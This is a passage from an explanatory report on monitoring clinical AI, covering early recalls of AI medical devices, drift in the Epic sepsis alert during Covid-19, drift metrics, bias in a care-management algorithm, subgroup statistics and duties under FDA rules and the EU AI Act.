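A new device, or an old one with new AI, has no complaint history on which to test a sorting tool. Some evidence also suggests that AI devices often have problems early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). Under 510(k), a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most such devices need no new trial in patients.

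The 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for each device it affected, so one fault in a shared component could count several times. They included recalls for any reason, and some, such as the 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones, may have had nothing to do with AI. The largest group, 109 recalls, involved diagnostic or measurement errors, where an AI fault is more plausible but not certain.

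The early timing may partly reflect how new the devices were. When the researchers looked, a device cleared in late 2023 could only have been recalled within its first year or so, while the comparison figure comes from devices cleared between 2008 and 2017. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it could have missed some AI faults fixed through such updates.

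Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company. This does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because the products companies validate may differ from those they don't. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in a sample of 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment, though, the evidence was much weaker and compatible with no difference.

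In the same study, half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. A company that reduces complaint review after a quiet first year would therefore do so too early to catch many of the faults that lead to recalls. A company also needs to restart the period of close review when it adds AI to an established device. TruDi, for example, had been on the market for about three years when machine learning was added.

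Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems reported for the recalled devices. Problems with how people used the device were the most common, affecting 12 of the 43 devices, followed by software problems, which affected 11. The figures don't show that these problems caused the recalls, but they are another reason not to let a clerk or an AI close a complaint just because the surgeon accepted the blame.

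## Drift in a hospital sepsis alert

The TruDi reports increased after the company changed its software, but at the University of Michigan's hospital in spring 2020, the patient population changed. The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on data in their record, and a score at or above a set threshold triggers an alert.

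In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine co-written by the committee's chair. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to drift, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients with a fever now had a virus that did not exist when Epic built the model.

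Neither account records what the hospital's IT and data staff did, but the letter recommends how to divide the work. Clinicians should report when the model's predictions don't fit their judgement, or when their patients or practice have changed. Routine IT procedures should flag any hospital-wide change to the systems that feed the model. The committee should monitor the model's performance and tell clinicians what happened to the concerns they reported. This feedback is easy to neglect, but a nurse who hears nothing back has little reason to report the next problem.

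### Were there really more alerts?

Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the data by the week of each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
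| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 400 additional alerts a day.

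The nurses were therefore probably right about the number of alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is less certain that the alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. But even a correct alert can be a burden on an overstretched ward, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections.

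In the table, the number of alerts after one week looked normal because there were fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. A week later, that share was well above anything in the previous two months. The figures are totals for 24 hospitals, and the smaller ones varied a lot, but Michigan might have noticed the change before the nurses complained if it had monitored the share.

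### A weak alert before the pandemic

The model had problems even before Covid-19. Researchers at Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

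Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

Drift monitoring can't reveal a problem like this, because it compares a model's present behaviour with its past behaviour. The alert could have been stable in 2019 while missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. A hospital or company therefore has to test a model on its own cases before monitoring it for drift.

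### Why different teams see different changes

Drift can start with a change in the patients, in medical practice or in the computer system, and the people who work with each are likely to notice it first.

| What changes | Example | Who can notice first | Why others may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A hospital takes over rural clinics and its patients become older | Data scientists, or the staff who see the new patients | Each patient looks ordinary on their own |
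| How the inputs relate to the truth | Fever more often means a virus | Clinicians | The input statistics may look normal, and confirmed diagnoses arrive late |
| The software or the supplier's model | An update stores a measurement in a different way | IT staff | Nobody at the bedside knows about the update |

A model's inputs can change for reasons that seem unrelated to illness. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for finding hip fractures that had learned to rely on the type of X-ray scanner and the date of the order. The model did significantly worse when researchers compared images that matched on such details. Buying a new scanner could therefore suddenly make such a model less accurate, and the hospital's purchasing department would know about the scanner before any data scientist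 did.

The meaning of an input can also change while its name stays the same. A positive result on older blood tests for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, almost always meant a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions. Doctors soon learn to interpret the new test differently, but a model trained on the old one still treats a positive result as a sign of a heart attack.

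Software changes tend to be sudden. In another of the supplement's examples, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care became much less accurate when the hospital switched record systems, because the new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers fixed the problem by changing how the model received its data, but first somebody had to connect the drop in accuracy with the date of the switch, which IT would know.

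Even a change to the alert settings can affect how well a sepsis model performs. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's model on almost 32,000 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. When they judged every prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62. When they simulated muting, which silences the system for eight hours after an alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Turning on muting should therefore go through the same assessment as a change to the model, although an IT analyst who does it to help tired staff may see it as a minor setting.

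### Measuring drift with the population stability index

The EU's draft Annex 22 would require drug makers to define measures of drift for their AI. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the present distribution of an input or score with an earlier one. The analyst divides the values into bands and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

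Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the expected share usually comes from the data used to train or test the model. Suppose half of a hospital's patients used to be 65 or older, and now 70% are.

| Age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 65 and over | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
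| Total | | | | | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so neither band can contribute a negative amount, and a rise in one can't cancel a fall in the other. The index would also be 0.17 if 70% of the patients were now under 65, so the analyst has to look at the bands to see which way the population moved.

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. The sepsis alerts show that this rule can mislead. When the 24-hospital figures are split into just two bands, "alert" and "no alert", the index is only 0.03 two weeks after the first Covid-19 case and 0.10 after three weeks. A team that waited for 0.25 would have done nothing while the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. More score bands might have given a higher value, but the analyst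 would have had to choose them beforehand.

A better limit would depend on the consequences for staff and patients. For the sepsis alert, nurses could say how many alerts per shift they can properly assess, and the data scientist could set the alarm somewhat below that number.

### Why an alarm doesn't show harm, or silence safety

Suppose a hospital closes its maternity ward. Its patients are now older on average and more likely to be male, so the index rises sharply for both age and sex. But if the model was equally accurate for all the remaining patients, nobody is worse off. The alarm is a reason for the team to investigate, though the investigation should be short in this case.

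The opposite case, in which the alert gets worse but the index doesn't change, is more dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a fever, and 60 of those 100 have bacterial sepsis. A virus then spreads while another infection becomes less common. There are still 100 patients with a fever, but only 20 have bacterial sepsis. The index for fever is zero, yet an alert based on fever is now right 20% of the time instead of 60%. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, points out that stable totals can also hide deterioration in one group of patients.

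The hospital could measure the alert's accuracy directly, but this takes time because it first needs to know which patients had sepsis. Treatment also distorts the measurement. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the record shows an alert without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem. A very useful alert could therefore appear to be getting worse.

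The error can also make the alert look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis from records partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. An expert who reviews a sample of cases without seeing the alerts could correct some of these errors, though not the effect of early treatment.

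When a team has reliable outcomes, it can express drift as a number of patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* did this for an intensive-care sepsis model trained on data from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017 to 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its original performance suggested. A doctor can judge whether that is acceptable much more easily than they can judge an index of 0.17. A case the model misses harms the patient only if nobody else notices the sepsis in time.

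### Who may tolerate, restrict, retrain or switch off

Once a team has confirmed that a model is doing worse, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. Someone has to choose between these. A sensible division of authority for a sepsis alert might be:

| Response | When it makes sense | Who approves it |
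|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the drift | The additional errors are few and staff catch them | The senior clinician responsible for the alert, with written reasons and a date to look again |
| Restrict the model | It still works well on some wards or for some patients | The AI committee, after a data scientist has checked the results for those patients |
| Recalibrate or retrain | There are enough recent cases with known outcomes | The AI committee, after a test on current patients |
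| Switch it off | The alerts distract staff from sicker patients, or nobody can tell which alerts to believe | The senior clinician on duty for a short pause, the AI committee for a longer one |

IT staff carry out each of these decisions but shouldn't make them alone, because switching off an alert could deprive some patients of a useful warning. During the Michigan study period, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. Some of them might have benefited from the warning. To flag them, the model triggered alerts in about 22 hospital stays a day. Whether those four patients a week justify the interruptions is a clinical judgement, and the answer may differ in a pandemic, when each interruption takes a nurse away from a sicker patient.

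This makes the decision harder than stopping a vial inspection machine, where the main harm from an unnecessary stop is lost production time. A hospital that pauses an alert needs a substitute, such as regular sepsis checks by the bedside nurse. It should also keep the model calculating scores without showing them to staff. The data scientist can then compare the scores with patient outcomes, which gives the committee evidence for deciding whether to turn the alert back on.

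The conditions for a pause are easier to agree on before anything goes wrong. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a review of AI in radiology, recommends that drift monitoring have an owner and "stop rules". For example, if more than 15% of patients have an alert for three days in a row, a rule might require the committee's chair to decide within a day whether to continue. In the 24-hospital data, such a rule would have forced a decision about two weeks after the first Covid-19 case. It also means that the person who switches off the alert does not have to defend a personal judgement later.

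In a drug or device company, the process owner could take the senior clinician's place. As with the vial inspection machine, QA should have to agree before anyone restarts the system or tolerates the drift for long.

### Changes that FDA approves in advance

If the model is a medical device, retraining it may require a new submission to FDA, which is normally needed for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wanted to retrain its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for permission. Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

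The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. If FDA has approved the plan and a later change follows it, the company doesn't need a new submission, but people inside the company still have to approve the change through its own quality system.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert plans to retrain it on each hospital's recent data. The plan could keep the inputs and kinds of patients the same, require a test on cases the model has not seen, and set a minimum share of sepsis cases that the new version must catch. If the new version fails the test, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to offer the alert for children if FDA had authorised it only for adults.

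*A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* notes that FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA have agreed on five guiding principles for these plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and written with the device's whole life in mind.

A plan would probably have helped little in April 2020. Retraining needs patients whose outcomes are known, and the hospital had only a few weeks of Covid-19 cases. A plan is better suited to slow, foreseeable drift, such as an ageing population, and it has no effect unless someone detects the drift.

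In September 2025 FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources companies and hospitals rely on, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance falls, and how the way people use a device affects the results. The request created no new requirements. The questions covered much of what a hospital or company would need to settle before it could monitor drift, which suggests that FDA saw no established method to adopt.

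### The model and its monitoring since 2020

At some point after the pause, the Michigan hospital turned the original model back on and used it until introducing the second version in late 2024. Epic had released that version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at Michigan and three other health systems.

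The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUC, calculated per visit or stay, ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the flagged patients at Michigan developed sepsis, and 26% at the best site. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

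The counting method also affects the result. The Tufts study found an AUC of 0.86, close to the results above, when it used one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction. With the second method, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. If a hospital changes its counting method between two reports, staff may mistake the resulting difference for model drift.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Someone at each hospital that still uses the original has to decide whether to keep it now that a better model is available.

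In a 2024 survey, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% said they had done so for all or most (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). These figures may be too optimistic, because about half of the hospitals answered, typically through their chief information officer, and a single check after installation would have counted as much as a weekly chart. In the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health risks, such as sepsis, but *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives no new figures for monitoring.

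*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) gives a less reassuring picture, based on interviews with 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but they described mostly improvised monitoring, and the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan. One interviewee recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The sample is small and can't show how common such failures are, but the interviews help explain what a "yes" in the survey might mean.

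Each group had reasons to leave the work to someone else. One machine-learning researcher did not think researchers were responsible for making sure a model works well on the wards. Interviewees thought hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old software running. Clinicians have little time to assess a model and often lack the training. They also see too few similar cases to recognise a pattern, such as an alert that works badly for one group of patients.

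The survey suggests another reason, which is that each body accountable for evaluating predictive AI may assume another is watching for drift. In 74% of the hospitals, more than one body was accountable, and in a quarter of them four were. Hospitals most often named a special AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%), and least often IT staff (41%). Having several bodies makes sense when each can see a different kind of drift.

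A study by Dolin and others found plans for monitoring after release for only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models, according to the review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without a published plan, but a hospital can't assume that its supplier will notice drift, especially if it affects only that hospital's patients.

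One of the experts Owens and colleagues interviewed suggested copying the US rules for hospital laboratories. A laboratory has to check that a test works locally even if FDA has already approved it, and must appoint a director who is the single point of contact but can delegate the checks. Under similar rules for AI, nurses, IT staff and data scientists could each watch for the changes they are best placed to see, and one named person would be responsible for making sure this monitoring happens.

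## Bias between groups of patients

The quality team that approved a deviation tool's outputs one by one did not notice that the tool underrated problems at one site. Reviewers can miss a difference in a model's performance between groups of patients in the same way, even if its overall error rate stays the same for years.

Suppose a company's AI sorts side-effect reports into serious and non-serious. It catches 92% of serious reports overall, but only 84% of those about pregnant women. A reviewer who rereads every report might see ten serious ones about pregnant women in a month. The AI would miss about one of them at 92%, and one or two at 84%. She would correct each mistake and have no reason to suspect a pattern. To find the gap, someone needs to have counts of the serious reports and the missed ones for each group, and the duty to compare them.

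### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital.

The algorithm read a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost the next year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

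Obermeyer and colleagues could examine a commercial algorithm more closely than outside researchers usually can, because they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
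| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, so a score based on cost understated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting to appointments and lower trust in the health system.

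To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors reviewed the referred patients one at a time, with information from each patient's records, but this corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, so these figures don't measure only the doctors' judgement. But a doctor looking at one patient's score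 couldn't have known that White patients with the same score were usually healthier.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows who and what fell within the top 3% of scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of patients who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
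| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness made it worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and it nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the target combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

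### Who inside could have found it?

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, ethics and compliance teams, and clinicians may each have lacked some of the knowledge needed to notice the problem. That is plausible, but each group could also have assumed that another was checking for it, as with drift in hospitals.

The maker's data scientists were probably in the best position to find the bias. The maker repeated the analysis once outsiders showed it the result, so a lack of data can't have been the main obstacle. An analyst at the hospital could also have found the bias. Either would have needed each patient's score, race and some measure of health other than cost.

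The measure of health is easy to overlook. An analyst who compared the two groups by cost would have reported that the algorithm was fair. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

A subject matter expert should therefore choose what to compare. A nurse who runs the programme could have pointed out that it exists to help sick people, some of whom rarely see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question that QA could ask without knowing statistics: is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs? In a drug or device company, the process owner could be accountable for the comparison, a data scientist could carry it out, and QA could withhold approval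 until the expert has answered that question.

The same mistake could easily happen in complaint handling. If a company trains an AI on which complaints its staff investigated, the AI learns to predict what staff paid attention to. If staff rarely followed up complaints written in poor English, the AI will also give those complaints low priority, and its answers will closely match the old records.

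### When the overseers know that the AI may discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which overseers, unlike the doctors in the care programme, were warned that the algorithm was biased. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

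The applicants came from a group of 528 people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added more sums correctly or repaid more.

Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

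Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

When either AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence on each choice was still enough to reverse the overall preference. No professional could have detected the effect in 12 choices, but the researchers could because they had more than 5,000 for each kind of advice.

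The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices equally with and without AI. In interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

The experiment involved small sums and no patients, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital or drug company. The "fair" AI was fair only in a limited sense, because it still used income and education, which can differ between groups. The care-management algorithm shows that leaving out race doesn't prevent racial bias.

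A longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the decisions that result after people intervene, reviewing overrides, and giving overseers data on their own biases. For a company whose staff review AI outputs, this means comparing patient groups twice, once on what the AI proposed and once on the final records. Reviewers might correct most of the AI's errors for one group but few for another, and a test of the AI alone would miss that difference.

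### How certain is a gap between 84% and 92%?

The share of true cases that a system catches is its sensitivity. In the example of the side-effect reports, the 92% comes from several thousand serious reports, but the 84% for pregnant women comes from only 100. Another 100 would probably give a somewhat different figure. A common formula for the 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, is:

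p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of true cases. If p is 0.84 and n is 100, the result is 0.84 ± 0.07, or about 77% to 91%.

The top of this range is just below 92%, so the gap is probably real. If the AI were truly 92% sensitive for pregnant women, it would miss 16 or more of 100 serious reports only about 0.6% of the time. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. The AI could be missing anywhere from one to 15 additional reports in every 100.

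The 0.6% also applies only if the company planned to check only this group. If it checks 20 groups of the same size, and the AI works equally well for all of them, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will look this bad.

The table shows how the range narrows with more cases. The formula is only rough for the smallest group.

| Serious reports in the group | Reports the AI caught | 95% interval |
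|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 70% to 98% |
| 100 | 84 | 77% to 91% |
| 400 | 336 | 80% to 88% |
| 1,600 | 1,344 | 82% to 86% |

With 25 serious reports, the range includes 92%, so an analyst might report "no significant difference". This would be true but almost meaningless, because the range also includes 70%. To halve the range, the company needs four times as many cases. If it receives 100 serious reports about pregnant women a year, it needs another three years to go from 100 to 400, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

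The company also has to decide which kind of error to compare. Suppose an alert catches 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, in both of two groups. If 20% of the first group has the disease, 69% of its alerts are correct. If only 5% of the second group has it, 32% are, so staff spend a much larger share of their responses there on false alerts. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes equal error rates and equally reliable alerts as competing definitions of fairness that are fundamentally incompatible. For a tool that screens for harm, missed cases are probably the more important comparison.

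### Acting before the numbers are certain

As with missed serious cases in general, the data scientist reports the range and a safety physician judges whether it is tolerable. Because the AI may miss an additional 15 reports per 100, the physician could decide the same day to have people read every report about a pregnant woman that the AI labels non-serious. At 60 such reports a month and ten minutes each, this would take ten hours a month.

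The rereading also provides the missing data, because every report a person checks adds to the count. The company can therefore restrict the AI and collect more evidence at the same time. Retraining costs more and could make the AI worse for other groups, so it usually makes sense to wait for a narrower range first.

The process owner should need QA's agreement to lift the restriction, as with other cuts in review. If a group is so small that collecting the evidence would take many years, people could keep reading its reports. CIOMS accepts that, for populations with too little data, a company may need safety measures that don't use AI.

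The physician and the data scientist should agree beforehand on how large a gap between patient groups requires action. They will have to choose the number themselves. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use for bias.

### Duties to look for bias

In drug safety, the most detailed advice is in the fairness chapter of the CIOMS report. It makes the organisation that uses an AI responsible for making sure the AI does not introduce bias that puts patients at risk. The organisation should check whether the training and test data represent the relevant groups, measure performance in those groups where possible, and keep monitoring for bias after launch, at a frequency that depends on the risk.

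The chapter gives examples of how the harm could arise. An AI that prioritises cases may do worse on reports from some Asian countries if its training data contained few of them. If software that removes duplicates wrongly flags more reports from one country as duplicates, analysts may miss a safety signal there or find it late. The chapter recommends involving subject matter experts but leaves each company to decide who makes the comparison. As a consensus report, it has no legal force.

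FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software recommends that makers show how a device performs in subgroups, such as patients of different sex, age, race or ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but a maker that leaves out these results can expect questions when it applies for authorisation.

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids US health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these tools include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The care-management algorithm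 did not use race, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital that only completes the search may never compare the tool's results by race.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. The US health department (HHS) lists the affected sections in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), and the section on decision-support tools is not among them. HHS added in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination.

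How strictly it will do so is less certain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the department had removed several online compliance resources and that its enforcement plans had become less clear. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the department has also stopped using disparate impact as a test of discrimination in its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another, as the care-management algorithm did. Section 1557 is a separate law, but hospitals may now ask whether the department would still pursue an unintended difference like that one.

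The Section 1557 rule doesn't usually apply to a drug company's own quality system. It may still affect a device maker when a hospital asks for subgroup results before buying.

### The privacy objection

Comparing groups requires knowing which patients belong to each, and patients may not want a drug or device company to record their ethnicity. CIOMS warns that people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data that includes their postcode, birth date, sex and ethnicity. This risk is greatest for small groups, for which bias is also hardest to measure. Privacy rules generally require companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and a company does not need to know a patient's ethnicity to investigate a faulty surgical instrument.

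One reply is that not knowing which groups patients belong to doesn't protect them from bias. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Many comparisons also need no new data, because side-effect reports often include the patient's age and sex, and the company knows each report's country and language.

The company may not need to hold ethnicity data itself. A hospital that already has the data could run the comparison and send back only the number of true cases in each group and how many of them the AI caught. The hospital could leave out groups so small that a count might identify someone, but any bias against those groups would then stay hidden. If the company does hold the data, it can give access to one analyst and keep it from the staff who review cases. It could also ask patients to volunteer the information, but those who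 agree may differ from those who refuse.

EU data protection law allows companies to use data on ethnicity or health only under specific exceptions. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must also restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

CIOMS suggests changing the patient's sex in the input and checking whether the output changes, which requires no additional personal data. A company could do this with 500 old side-effect reports in an afternoon. If the AI classifies the same chest pain as serious in a man but non-serious in a woman, the company has found a problem. But the test only works for characteristics included in the input. It would have missed the racial bias in the care-management algorithm, which had no field for race.

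## The EU AI Act: duties of the maker and of the organisation using the system

The rule on using ethnicity data to correct bias is part of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must assign people to oversee it. If a hospital buys a sepsis alert, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

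*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. For medical devices, the postponed duties now start on 2 August 2028.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as recruitment. Medicines law is not in Annex I, and making medicines is not a use listed in Annex III.

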